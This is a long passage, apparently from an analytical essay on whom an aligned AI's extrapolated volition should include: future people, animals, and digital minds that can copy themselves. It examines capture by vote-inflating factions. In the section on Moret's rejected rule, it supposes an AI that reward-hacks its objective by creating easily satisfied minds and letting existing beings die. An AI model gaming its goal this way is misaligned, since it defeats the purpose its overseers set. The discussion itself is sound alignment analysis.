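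The main objection is that future people can neither appoint nor dismiss these representatives. Tännsjö thinks this defeats the proposal. Kavka and Warren had replied that lawyers and trustees already act for unborn heirs, but Tännsjö doubts that the comparison applies to democratic politics. González-Ricoy also reports Anja Karnein's worry that representatives will promote their own agendas in the name of people who can't contradict them.

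Dobson answers that environmentalists would hold the representatives to account, because they care about posterity and know about the environment. Ekeli objects that other people care about posterity too, that future people also have a stake in public debt and pensions, and that people reasonably disagree about what is best for them. Environmentalists would also get two votes each, although Dobson suggests that they might give up their ordinary one. González-Ricoy surveys other theorists who loosen the idea of representation, so that someone might represent future people by sharing their interests, or by having the independence and expertise to act as they would.

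An AI with accurate models of future people would meet the demand for expertise better than any official. But the worry about hidden agendas would remain, because someone must still choose which future to model, and the people who would have lived in the other futures cannot object to that choice.

Ekeli's own plan avoids the need to choose. Any third of the legislators, all elected in the ordinary way, could delay a law until after the next election or demand a referendum if they made a plausible case that the law would seriously harm future people. A constitutional court would settle disputes about whether the case was plausible. A similar rule for CEV might let a third of the living extrapolated volitions suspend an irreversible step. Because the unborn would not be counted, nobody could gain votes by promising to have descendants. But a third of the living could also delay a cure or a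 rescue, and designers would need some substitute for the court.

### Could later generations correct the weights?

The down-weighting assumption does not fit most future people. Once they exist, they will have as good a claim to a vote as anyone alive now, so taking their vote away would be a new injustice. Designers who give them too much influence over the first decision therefore cannot plan to correct this by removing them from the base later.

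They might instead hope to reduce the weight of people who do not yet exist. But if those people vote on the change, the arithmetic is worse than it was for mammals. With 10¹⁴ future people and a simple majority rule, the change would need votes from 49.996 percent of them even if all 8 billion living people voted for it.

Waiting to see who is born would not expose the error either, because a swamped decision can create the evidence that its voters belonged in the base. Suppose the towns side wins by 20 to 18 and its 16 descendants are born. Reviewers sixty years later would find 16 real people with an ordinary claim to a vote, all content with the towns. The wild side's 12 descendants might never have been born, so counting them would look like the forecasting mistake. If the wild side had won, the review could have vindicated that result in the same way.

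It would be safer to give people votes when they come to exist, as Moret proposes for new beings generally, and to leave as much as possible for them to decide. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to keep options open where humankind's course is still unpredictable. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson 2010) defends a similar idea, democratic trusteeship, in which the living protect their successors' ability to govern themselves. But delaying votes gives future people no protection against irreversible choices made before they exist, and some of those choices, including how many people there will be, cannot be postponed until they do.

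## Including all sentient beings: Moret's proposal and the minds an AI could create to please itself

In 2023 Adrià Moret proposed Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), under which an AI would do what all sentient beings would agree they wanted after long reflection in better circumstances. A being is sentient in this sense if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, so the extrapolation base would include humans, farmed and wild animals, and any digital minds that can feel. New sentient beings would get a vote once they exist.

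Moret thinks that an AI able to extrapolate humans could probably extrapolate squirrels too. Squirrels can't reflect on their values, but humans would also need help to work out their own extrapolated volitions. The squirrel itself wouldn't change, because the AI would alter only its model of the squirrel's mind. Moret makes the same point against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who objected that CEV would in effect replace humankind with an enhanced version of itself.

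### The case against a base of humans only

Moret begins with two proposals that almost everyone would reject. One extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and the other extrapolates only men. After enough reflection, the chief executive might care about everyone else's interests as much as his own, and men might care equally about women's. But they might not, and then nothing would protect the people outside the base. Moret argues that a base of all humans puts animals and digital minds in the same position, since the AI would care about them only as far as humans did.

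In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued, much as Yudkowsky had, that people need each other's cooperation to build an AI but don't need the cooperation of animals. Moret answered that, by that reasoning, a laboratory strong enough to ignore everybody else would have no reason to include anyone but its own members. The critic could reply that no laboratory is that strong, but then the case against a chief executive's AI would depend on how much power he had, and most people would think such an AI wrong however powerful he was.

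The comparison may understate the danger to animals. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and a chief executive resembles other humans far more than humans resemble chickens. Moret also points to factory farming. If men had kept all other humans in misery and killed almost all of them before adulthood, as humans do with farmed animals, a base of only men would look much more dangerous than it does now.

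Moret's main worry is astronomical suffering, which means suffering that vastly exceeds everything that has happened on Earth so far. An AI that followed human wishes might cause it in several ways:

- People who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets, or badly cleaned spacecraft might carry microbes that evolve into animals over many years.
- The AI might run sentient subprograms to do its work, and use suffering to steer them, much as evolution has used pain to steer animals.
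- Researchers might simulate human history or natural environments in enough detail for the simulated creatures to suffer, and other people might create suffering minds for entertainment.

Animals and digital minds are easier to harm on this scale than humans are. Digital minds are software, which is easy to copy. Wild animals breed and suffer without anyone's involvement, whereas humans in the same position would resist, try to improve their lives or stop having children. An unfamiliar kind of mind might also suffer without anyone noticing, because it may not be able to tell others about its pain as humans usually can.

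SCEV is meant to prevent astronomical suffering by giving the victims a say. If humans filled a planet with suffering animals, the animals would enter the base as soon as they existed, and their combined wish to stop suffering would almost certainly lead the AI to act. Moret concludes that astronomical suffering caused by the AI would become almost impossible. That seems too strong, because the AI would have to recognise the victims as sentient, and the suffering would already have begun by the time they had a say. The protection also depends on a large enough group of new beings immediately gaining great power over the result, which is what makes swamping possible.

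### How slight a chance of sentience is enough

Designers would have to choose the base without knowing for certain which beings are sentient. Moret argues that they don't need certainty, because an action that might harm a being is worse, other things equal, than one that can't. A being that might be sentient therefore has a moral claim, so SCEV would include every entity with a non-negligible chance of sentience. Moret thinks this covers almost all humans, animals and possible future digital minds, though he gives no figure for "non-negligible".

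This is a good argument for taking care not to hurt insects, but, as Yudkowsky argued about mammals, caring about a being's welfare doesn't require giving it a vote. Moret has to add that other beings need influence because humans can't be trusted to protect them. So the case for precautionary inclusion depends on both the chance of sentience and how indifferent humans would be to other beings after extrapolation.

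In the online discussion, Moret posted a passage he had cut from the published paper. It proposed weighting each being's interests by the probability that it is sentient, multiplied by how strong those interests would be if it were. This gives doubtful cases less weight than one vote per being would, but it may not be enough to prevent swamping. One critic put the number of ants at about 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for every human. If ants had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient, and their interests would be as strong as a human's if they were, they would still outweigh humankind by 2,500 to one. The two groups would have equal weight only if each ant counted for one 2.5-millionth of a human.

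Estimates of such weights vary widely. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a recent essay from an animal protection group, cites work by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on how much pleasure and suffering different animals can feel. The estimates for a pig run from 0.005 to 1.031 of a human's capacity, with a median of 0.515. For a shrimp they run from zero to 1.149, with a median of 0.031. If ants had the shrimp's median weight, they would outweigh humankind by about 77,500 to one, but if they had the shrimp's lowest weight, they would have no influence. Anima International would leave such quantitative questions to a wiser AI. SCEV can't postpone them entirely, because the weights determine whose volitions guide the AI while it looks for answers.

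Even perfect knowledge of which beings are sentient might not settle which to include. Moret treats sentience as a widely accepted sufficient condition for moral status, but Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* challenges this. Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, meaning that minds are nothing over and above material processes, then conscious experience probably lacks the special moral importance people give it. Designers who made sentience the test for inclusion would be taking a side in that dispute.

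### The rule that Moret rejects

Since SCEV includes future beings, it needs a rule for when they start to count. Under a simple rule, the AI would choose the action that best fulfils the extrapolated volitions of everyone expected to exist after it acts. Moret rejects this rule because the AI could create minds that are easy to satisfy.

Suppose 100 beings exist whose wishes conflict, so the AI can satisfy at most 70 of them. It could instead create 10,000 minds that, even after extrapolation, want a certain button pressed and nothing else, and then press the button.

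| What the AI does | Beings satisfied | Beings in existence afterwards | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the 100 as well as it can | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Creates 10,000 minds, presses the button and neglects the 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% |
| Does the same and lets the 100 die | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

The new minds would hold 99 percent of the weight, although none of the original 100 wanted them to exist. The AI would prefer to press the button whether it maximized the number of satisfied beings or their share of the total. If it maximized the share, it would also have a reason to let the original 100 die, because the rule ignores anyone who doesn't survive the action.

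Moret calls this reward hacking, scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Yudkowsky had described a similar failure in 2004, in which an AI trained to make humans smile fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. People who regained control could remove the smiley faces, which have no moral claims, but minds that love a button might be sentient. If they are, they would pass Moret's test for membership, and later reviewers would find no mistake about what they are. Anyone who wanted to reduce their weight would have to argue from how they came to exist and win a vote in which the minds held 99 percent of the weight.

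The rejected rule also makes the circularity of including future people in the base more dangerous, because the AI would look for the outcome whose inhabitants were easiest to please.

### The rule that Moret adopts

Under Moret's own rule, the AI always serves the beings that exist at the time it decides. After each action it adds any new beings to the base and then decides again. Let *S*(*a*, *B*) measure how well an action *a* fulfils the combined volitions of the beings in base *B*. The rejected rule maximises

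*S*(*a*, beings that exist after *a*),

while Moret's rule maximises

*S*(*a*, beings that exist now).

In the example, the AI now gains nothing by creating minds that love a button, because none of the 100 wants it to. Letting the 100 die would score very badly, since their wishes count when the AI decides.

The present members of the base, rather than the AI, now choose who is added to it. Moret thinks they would choose carefully because, once their volitions are extrapolated, they would understand that every being they create will join the base. They would therefore avoid creating vast numbers of minds with worthless wishes. This would probably stop them from losing control by accident, but a faction that understood the rule equally well could use it to take control.

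Suppose each of the 100 beings has one vote, a simple majority decides, and 51 of them share an aim that the other 49 oppose. The 51 ask the AI to create 1,000 minds that share their aim. In the next vote, the 51 and the new minds have 1,051 of the 1,100 votes, about 96 percent. The AI has followed its own rule, because at each step it served the majority of those who existed.

The 51 already had a majority, but the extra votes would let them override any protection that requires more than that. If *F* of the *H* present members belong to the faction, and a decision needs a share *t* of the votes, the faction can pass it alone after creating

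*N* = (*tH* − *F*) / (1 − *t*)

loyal minds. With 51 of 100, it needs 47 new minds to reach two-thirds, 390 to reach 90 percent and 4,800 to reach 99 percent. A constitution that requires two-thirds support for irreversible steps would therefore give the 49 little protection if creating voters needed only a simple majority.

### Would foresight, broad agreement or a limit on creation help?

The 49 could all foresee the capture, but they couldn't outvote the 51. Some of the 51 might still hesitate if they looked ahead. Before the new minds exist, the faction loses its majority if a single member leaves, so every member has some bargaining power. Afterwards the original 51 have less than 5 percent of the votes. If 26 of them chose what the new minds would want, the other 25 could end up as powerless as the 49. A faction united by one overriding aim would have less to fear, especially if the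 AI could design minds whose loyalties survived extrapolation. The 51 might also refuse because capture is unfair. Moret expects extrapolated minds to be more cooperative than present ones, but the rule does not require them to be.

Requiring broad agreement would give more protection. SCEV asks what sentient beings "would agree that they want", but sets no exact threshold. If new minds needed the approval of 90 of the 100, the 51 could not create their allies alone. But 90 members could still create 1,000 minds against the wishes of the other ten, and together with those minds they would hold 99 percent of the votes. The requirement would also have to cover what the new minds are like, since 95 members might welcome a larger population while only 51 agree on its values.

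A high threshold has its own problems. If it applied to every new sentient being, 11 of the 100 could stop everyone else from having children. If it exempted ordinary reproduction, a faction could grow by having more children, and insects would go on multiplying without anyone's approval. Someone outside the majority might also copy digital minds to gain votes, and if the rule covered only what the AI itself creates, they could do so without approval.

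Designers might instead limit how fast the base can grow. Suppose it can grow by at most 10 percent per round of decisions, and every new mind joins the 51. The opposing 49 would fall below a third of the votes after five rounds, below a tenth after 17 and below 1 percent after 41. Moret's AI updates the base after every action, so 41 rounds might pass very quickly. A limit per century would slow this down, but the result would eventually be the same.

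A permanent ceiling would prevent this. If the base of 100 could never gain more than 46 members, the 51 could never reach two-thirds. But the ceiling would also forbid new lives that nearly everyone wanted, and the 51 could repeal it unless the designers required more than a simple majority to do so. With that protection, the judgement of a few people at the start would permanently limit the size of the population, which is the kind of choice CEV was meant to avoid.

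Designers could let new beings exist freely but delay or reduce their votes. This would stop the 51 from gaining power by creating allies. But it would also weaken Moret's protection against astronomical suffering, because even a billion suffering minds could not make the AI help them while they waited for their votes. That protection depends on victims having full influence as soon as they exist.

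One compromise would give new minds an immediate right to have their own suffering stopped, but a vote on other matters only later. At first, the 1,000 allies could not help the 51 pass anything. A ruthless faction might respond by creating minds that suffer whenever the faction fails to get its way, so the AI would need a rule against rewarding people who do this. Until the new minds gained votes, the compromise would protect their welfare without giving their wishes power over the world, which is what Yudkowsky favours for animals.

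### Ants, aliens and utility monsters

In the capture example, 51 similar beings form the majority, but insects might be the majority in SCEV from the start. The critic who counted the ants also estimated that the resources one human needs could support about ten million of them. If ants and humans mattered equally, he argued, an AI would have to replace humankind with ants. Moret's rule doesn't go that far, because ants that don't exist yet have no vote, and so the AI would not replace humans merely to create more satisfied ants. But existing ants could outvote humans on how to use the world's resources.

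Moret conceded that ants or dust mites might take over if the AI followed their present wishes. He replied that extrapolation makes this much less clear, because extrapolated ants might instead want living ants to be raised to superhuman intelligence. SCEV also looks for the most coherent way to satisfy everyone, so it would cause human extinction only if no physically possible arrangement could be as coherent while respecting more human volitions. Moret thought this unlikely but "something to worry about".

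The reply about superhuman ants may make the resource problem worse. Twenty quadrillion superhuman minds would presumably need far more energy and material than 20 quadrillion ants, and they would still outnumber humans by 2.5 million to one. The reply about coherence is stronger, since an AI with vast resources might have room for both. But it depends on an aggregation rule that protects small groups, and Moret does not specify one. Later in the exchange he wrote that he found these worries "significantly more pressing", and that the discussion had made him less inclined to favour implementing SCEV.

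Predators raise a similar problem. Yudkowsky worried about what extrapolated animals might want, and Moret replied that their victims would be in the base too. A predator's wish to hunt would compete with its prey's wish not to suffer, which is probably among the strongest wishes any being can have. The critic agreed that the prey would win, since they usually outnumber predators, but asked what would happen to the predators. They would have to die out or eat something else, and the AI would have to replace predation and disease with another way to control populations. Moret saw nothing wrong in principle with intervening in nature. If he is right, the result is good, but it still shows how a numerous class could decide what happens to a whole ecosystem.

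Another participant imagined a huge alien civilisation whose members mildly dislike that humans exist but would never bother to attack them. An AI that added up the strength of everyone's preferences might still kill all humans once it discovered the aliens, because so many small dislikes would outweigh the human wish to live. If each human's wish to live were a million times as strong as each alien's dislike, about 8 quadrillion aliens would be enough to outweigh 8 billion humans.

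Moret answered that the AI might always be able to find an arrangement that satisfied both sides adequately, and that situations where it couldn't might be very unlikely. Moret also argued that failures of cooperation between powerful agents would be a problem for every proposal of this kind, including CEV. This last answer is only partly convincing. A human majority could mistreat a human minority under CEV, but CEV would give these aliens no votes, while SCEV would give them votes automatically as soon as the AI found them.

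Another objection concerned utility monsters, beings that gain or suffer so much that their interests outweigh everyone else's. Moret replied that under his rule for new beings, an AI has no reason of its own to create them. The objector accepted this but answered that the AI would still side with them if they came to exist for some other reason. Moret's rule controls only the AI's motives for creating beings, so it does not cover beings that arrive from elsewhere or that someone else creates.

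### Why Moret stops short of recommending SCEV

Moret argues that there are very strong reasons to prefer SCEV to CEV if it would work as intended, but that other reasons may outweigh them in practice. He does not conclude that designers should try to build SCEV.

One danger is a near miss, a design that is almost right but fails badly because of a small error. An AI that cared about digital minds might create enormous numbers of them. If it then failed to recognise their suffering, or gave it too little weight, the result could be the astronomical suffering that SCEV was meant to prevent. An AI that ignored digital minds would be less likely to create so many. Moret also considers an accident in which the AI maximises the opposite of its intended goal. The opposite of what every sentient being wants would be far worse than the opposite of a narrower or less admirable goal.

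The other reason is political. Some of the people who control the AI may strongly prefer a human-only base, and an attempt to impose SCEV could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off than if nobody had tried. Moret therefore thinks it may sometimes be better to pursue something closer to CEV.

*AI Alignment* (2025), a later paper that Moret wrote with the philosopher Peter Singer, Yip Fai Tse and Soenke Ziesche, argues for a weaker principle, that people should prevent harm to animals when this doesn't require a significant sacrifice. Concern for animals under this principle doesn't depend on giving them votes, so a large population of ants could not take over by outvoting everyone else. But the principle doesn't cover what an AI should do when protecting animals would require a significant sacrifice, which is when they would most need influence of their own.

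Anima International similarly looks for the smallest set of values that would make an AI reliably good for animals. One candidate is compassion and fairness towards every being capable of suffering or autonomy, whether biological or artificial. The essay doubts that present training methods could teach an AI precise moral weights. Developers might train a language model to state that it is 98 percent confident that animals are sentient, but it would not necessarily act accordingly. This is a practical obstacle to the weighting scheme Moret offered in reply to his critics, because with 20 quadrillion ants in the base, a small error in the weight given to each ant could change who controls the result.

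## Including digital minds that can be copied: one vote for each mind

Whoever owned enough hardware could choose how many digital minds exist, whereas nobody chose the number of ants. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, democracies must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The designers of an extrapolation base that gives every digital mind a vote face the same choice.

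Extrapolation makes it harder to manufacture votes. A mind built to love a political party might stop loving it after learning more and thinking longer, so its maker would have to predict what it would come to want. People who copy themselves don't need to make that prediction, because an exact copy starts from the same mind and the same extrapolation leads it to the same wishes. Even if they have no idea what they would want after long reflection, they can be confident that a thousand fresh copies would want it too.

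### Copies and children

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", digital copies of human minds that work for subsistence wages because copying them is so easy. Hanson, an economist, thinks that such an economy might double every month. If the number of minds doubled that fast, one million would become about 8.2 billion after 13 months and outnumber humankind. In general, *N*₀ minds that double every *d* months draw level with *H* humans after

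*d* × log₂(*H*/*N*₀)

months.

| Digital minds at the start | Doublings needed to outnumber 8 billion humans | Time if they double monthly | Time if they double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 2 years 9 months | 33 years |
| 1,000 | 23 | 1 year 11 months | 23 years |
| 1 million | 13 | 1 year 1 month | 13 years |
| 100 million | 7 | 7 months | 7 years |

The starting number matters surprisingly little. Cutting it by a factor of a thousand adds only ten doublings.

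Human populations can also grow exponentially, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why populations of digital minds could grow much faster. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a helpless baby, while a mature digital mind can be copied as soon as there is hardware to run the copy. Copies that earn more than their hardware costs can pay for more hardware, so growth continues until something else runs short. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within part of one human lifetime.

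Copies also share their original's views more reliably than children share their parents'. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about what would happen to democracy if people could copy themselves, one commenter observed that children already tend to share their parents' politics, but that ems (brain emulations) could design their descendants much more precisely. If a child has a probability *r* of sharing the parents' view and otherwise opposes it, each child adds 2*r* − 1 votes to that side's lead on average. With *r* at 70 percent, a million children add about 400,000 votes to the lead some 18 years later, while a million exact copies add a million votes at once.

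### Growth without a plan, and the race before a census

Digital minds could dominate the base even if nobody creates them for their votes. Companies might run billions of them as workers or companions, and some kinds would multiply faster than others. Suppose two kinds start with a million minds each, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months. After a year there are about 4.1 billion of the first and 64 million of the second, so the faster kind has more than 98 percent of the digital vote. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

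The makeup of the electorate can change even if its size stays the same. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and replace them with copies of the newest edition. If ten billion digital workers had votes, a routine upgrade could replace most of the extrapolation base overnight, and the company releasing it might be thinking only about productivity.

Other people would make copies for the sake of the votes. In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) examines how AI persons who could divide at will would strain any system of individual rights. In one example, a wealthy "Robo-Elon" makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register them for the November elections. In another, he makes them the day before a census.

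If an AI extrapolates everyone alive at a certain moment, announcing that moment in advance would start a race to make copies. If the copies doubled every month, a year's notice would be enough to turn each mind into 4,096. Suppose that two rival factions have a billion human members each, and the other six billion people belong to neither. If one faction makes 20 billion copies and its rival makes none, it gets 75 percent of the votes. If both make 20 billion, each gets about 44 percent, so neither has gained on the other despite the spending. But the other six billion people's share falls from 75 percent to 12.5 percent. Neither faction can safely stop making copies unless it trusts the other to stop as well.

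### What counts as one mind?

Giving each mind one vote requires counting the minds. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) imagines a "fission-fusion monster", an AI of human-level intelligence that can split and merge at will. On 1 November it splits into a million minds, each with all its memories. On 2 November they all vote for their favourite candidate, and on 3 November they merge back into one. An AI that counted voters on 2 November would find a million, each with an apparently honest claim to a vote. Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post, *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), also considers AI systems with overlapping parts, which may not divide into whole individuals at all.

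Designers would also have to decide how to count minds that run at different speeds or are kept in storage. They might give one vote to every copy, one to every distinct mind, or votes in proportion to how much experience a mind has in a year.

| Copies of one program | One vote per copy | Votes by yearly experience | One vote per distinct mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs at human speed | 2 | 2 | 1 |
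| One run at ten times human speed | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten runs at a tenth of human speed | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One run at human speed and one paused copy | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things equal, although the extra experience feels the same. Running the program in half the time doesn't change the total. A fast mind therefore has more experience in a year only because it does more computation.

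Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest a different way of counting. If one being splits into five nearly identical ones, and one of the five dies ten minutes later, its death seems less tragic than the death of a unique being. The five may therefore not yet be separate people in every way that matters. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

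One can accept both judgements. Running a mind in pain a second time might double the suffering, and so double the reason to stop it, without adding a second person whose wishes need a vote. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed building a political leader out of everyone's memories. Copying yourself would then gain you little, because the copies would have few memories that you didn't.

It is hard to explain why two humans who want exactly the same thing should get two votes if two new copies should not. The best answer is probably that the humans have lived two lives, whereas the copies have shared one. But the copies' lives diverge more every day. In Schwitzgebel's main example, an AI called Shriya duplicates herself, and one Shriya works in a laboratory while the other stays at home with their child. After some years they are clearly two people, though there was no particular day on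 which they became two. Even duplicates who spent 20 years living almost identical lives might count as two, since each would have had relationships with different people.

Counting every copy makes slow minds the cheapest source of votes. According to *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably down to at least a millionth of human speed. The hardware for one mind at human speed could therefore run a million slow ones, each with about half a minute of experience a year. They wouldn't need time to consider their votes, because the AI does the extrapolating. It could work equally well from a paused copy, which needs only storage.

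Allocating votes by amount of subjective experience would prevent this trick. It is arguably also fairer, since a four-year government lasts 40 subjective years for a mind running at ten times human speed. But commenters on *Ideas wanted* pointed out that if minds can pay to run faster, the rich would get more votes.

### How many digital minds there may be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) made two sets of forecasts for Rethink Priorities. The first, based on demand, estimates how many customers might adopt each possible use of digital minds, such as virtual friends, assistants, game characters, robot pets and replacements for office workers. The second, based on supply, projects the world's stock of AI chips, assumes that a small fraction of their capacity goes to digital minds, and calculates how many minds that capacity could run if each needed about as much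 computation as a small language model.

Both methods suggest between millions and tens of billions of digital minds over the coming decades. Shiller concludes there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, even without extreme assumptions. The upper end of the demand forecast, which Shiller gives only a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, is about 2.3 billion in 2030, 20 billion in 2035 and 91 billion in 2050. The optimistic supply forecast, in which digital minds use 0.1 percent of computing capacity, reaches 284 billion in 2050. If each human and each digital mind had one vote, 8 billion humans would then have less than 3 percent of the total.

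These numbers depend heavily on how Shiller counts. He counts the roles that digital minds fill, so one model on one cluster of chips that provides a hundred people with virtual friends counts as a hundred minds. Counting distinct programs might give only one. Caviola and Saad avoided counting individuals in their expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). According to Shiller, they asked how many years after the first digital mind is created it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. This avoids having to decide where one mind ends and another begins, but theories of welfare differ on what to measure.

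Shiller also assumes that people will build digital minds to serve ordinary needs, and that demand will limit their number more than computing power will. Votes would add to that demand. If someone seeking votes raised the share of computing capacity used for digital minds in the optimistic forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent, the same calculation would give nearly 3 trillion minds.

Many of the minds in these forecasts might have no claim to a vote. Shiller's definition requires only some of five outward traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in open-ended environments, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. It doesn't require consciousness, so the forecasts are better read as estimates of how many candidates for a vote designers will have to judge.

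Including digital minds as a precaution would admit a great many of them. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers AI systems that have a 15 percent chance of being persons, and notes that treating them as full equals would mean giving them a path to citizenship and the vote. If designers weighted each system's vote by that chance, much as Moret proposed for sentience, it would take about 53 billion systems to match the votes of 8 billion humans. A population of one million that doubled every month would reach that number after 16 months, compared with 13 months to match the human vote if each system had a full vote.

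### A vote that depends on one mind

Copying also affects whether an overrepresented group would vote to reduce its own weight. Mammals of different species might disagree about doing so, but fresh copies of one mind would all vote the same way. If the original would give up undue influence, its copies will correct the mistake however many there are; otherwise, none of them will help. A faction that makes copies to win votes is unlikely to choose a mind that would give up that influence.

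The correction would also have to come quickly. If wrongly included copies start with a tenth of the votes and double every month, they have 47 percent after three months and 64 percent after four.

### Whom each remedy wrongs

One remedy is to include only minds that existed on a certain date. If the date were in the future, people would race to make copies before it, so it would have to be in the past, before anyone had a reason to make copies for votes. Yudkowsky's base of everyone now alive works in much the same way for humans.

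A cut-off date wrongs minds created after it for ordinary reasons. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's. Like everyone else, she has to live under laws and economic arrangements, but she has no vote or other say in them, and her makers don't let her form political views for fear of angering customers. If the date applied only to digital minds, a human born the day Emma was created might get a vote when she did not. That would be hard to reconcile with a principle Bostrom and Shulman recommend, that beings differing only in what they are made of have the same moral status.

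A faction could get around the cut-off date by changing the voters already on the list. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram the goals of digital minds directly, and that experiments on one copy could reveal a weakness all the others share. The AI might prevent this by extrapolating each mind from a backup made on the cut-off date, but it would need to verify that nobody had forged the backups.

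Another remedy is to give an original mind and all its copies one vote between them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would probably change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share a vote with the copies. With *k* copies, the original and each copy would have 1/(*k* + 1) of a vote. Copying would then add no votes, so there would be no reason to rush to make copies before a census, and nobody would need to decide whether a second run of the same mind was a second person.

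The rule disadvantages copies who have become different people. The Shriya who stays at home did not choose to come into existence with half a vote, and if the other Shriya made 98 more duplicates, her share would shrink to a hundredth of a vote. The rule also leaves people's votes exposed to theft. Hanson expects most ems to fear that someone will steal and copy their minds. A thief who made 99 altered copies of a victim would control 99 percent of the victim's vote.

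A faction could evade the sharing rule by making minds that didn't count as copies. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum from exact duplication to the creation of a new child. If a mind had to be, say, 10 percent different from its creator to get its own vote, factions would make minds that were 10 percent different in ways that didn't affect their politics. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed closing this gap by dividing the creator's vote whenever anyone creates a new person, "electronic or flesh". The total number of votes would then stay constant. But if children inherited their parents' votes, an only child would end up with four times as many as someone with three siblings. And if the AI could not tell who had created whom, a faction could present its copies as unrelated, a problem economists have studied as voting under false identities.

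Bostrom and Shulman mention the narrower remedy of limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass-replication. This would reduce the incentive to make them without affecting lawful digital minds. But it would punish the copies for their maker's crime and treat them differently from identical minds made lawfully. Bostrom and Shulman accept this because they think beings with equal moral status need not have all the same legal rights. Even so, a large class of people without full political rights is close to the subordinate caste their principles are meant to prevent. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* predicted that licensing would produce either a huge disenfranchised majority or an illegal underworld that the government brutally suppressed.

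Another commenter wanted to punish the creator instead, by transferring the creator's property, rights and vote to the illegal clone. Someone replied that a mind about to be copied would have no reason to care which copy kept these, and that a hundred clones might each receive too little to live on. Factions could also make their copies in a country where mass-replication was legal. Such laws would not cover companies that created billions of minds for lawful purposes. Deciding which kinds of replication to forbid would be another of the choices that Baum argues designers can't leave to the group's own values.

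The last of these remedies is a waiting period. Schwitzgebel thinks 18 years would be too long for minds that are mature from the start, and considers seven, a typical wait for immigrants who want citizenship. The wait would be especially unfair to the short-lived minds that Shulman and Bostrom expect, which might be mature and capable but be replaced within months, before they could ever vote.

A seven-year wait would not stop a patient faction either. If a million minds double every month and each waits seven years, the number of eligible minds passes 8 billion after eight years and one month. Designers would also have to specify whether they meant calendar years or subjective years. A mind running at a thousand times human speed lives through seven subjective years in about two and a half days. If they meant calendar years, a faction could make its copies, pause them and store them cheaply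 until they qualified. And if the AI takes only one census, a seven-year wait is the same as a cut-off date seven years before the census.

### Regulating creation instead

Bostrom and Shulman's other option is to keep equal votes and control how many minds people make. They imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring parents to deposit enough money in advance to support the child. But deposits would let the rich create more voters than the poor, and whoever allocated the quotas would influence which values had a majority.

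Modest limits would not be enough. Schwitzgebel calculates that if every AI person could divide only once a year, their number could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. He suggests making reproduction about as costly and slow for AI systems as it is for humans, though the AI systems might find this needlessly restrictive. Enforcing such limits would require inspecting privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that examine everything on a machine, report any crime and then erase their memory of the rest. Every country would need these inspectors, because a single country that refused them could fill the extrapolation base with copied minds.

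Some digital minds would have fewer freedoms than humans under any of these arrangements, so they would need protection that doesn't depend on votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make it easier for digital minds to take over by giving them more legitimate power. An equal vote for each mind is one such right if digital minds can copy themselves at will.

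Shulman and Bostrom also consider letting digital minds become a large majority but designing most of them to be happy and to uphold the rights of humans and animals. A faction could use the same technique to capture the base. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer minds to consent, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. In practice, the protection would also have to survive extrapolation. If the new majority changed its mind about humans after long reflection, humans would have too few votes to stop it.

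## Voting when anyone can add voters: what the mathematics of false identities shows

Cut-off dates, shared votes and limits on copying all restrict who can vote. Designers could instead admit everyone and look for an aggregation rule under which nobody gains by adding voters. Researchers have studied such rules for more than twenty years, because one person can open many online accounts and vote from each.

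Majority voting is easy to exploit. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes an election in which one voter prefers A and two prefer B. The lone voter can open two more accounts and make A win by three votes to two. Picking one voter at random and choosing that voter's favourite is no better, since each extra account raises its owner's chance of being picked.

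### The rules that survive

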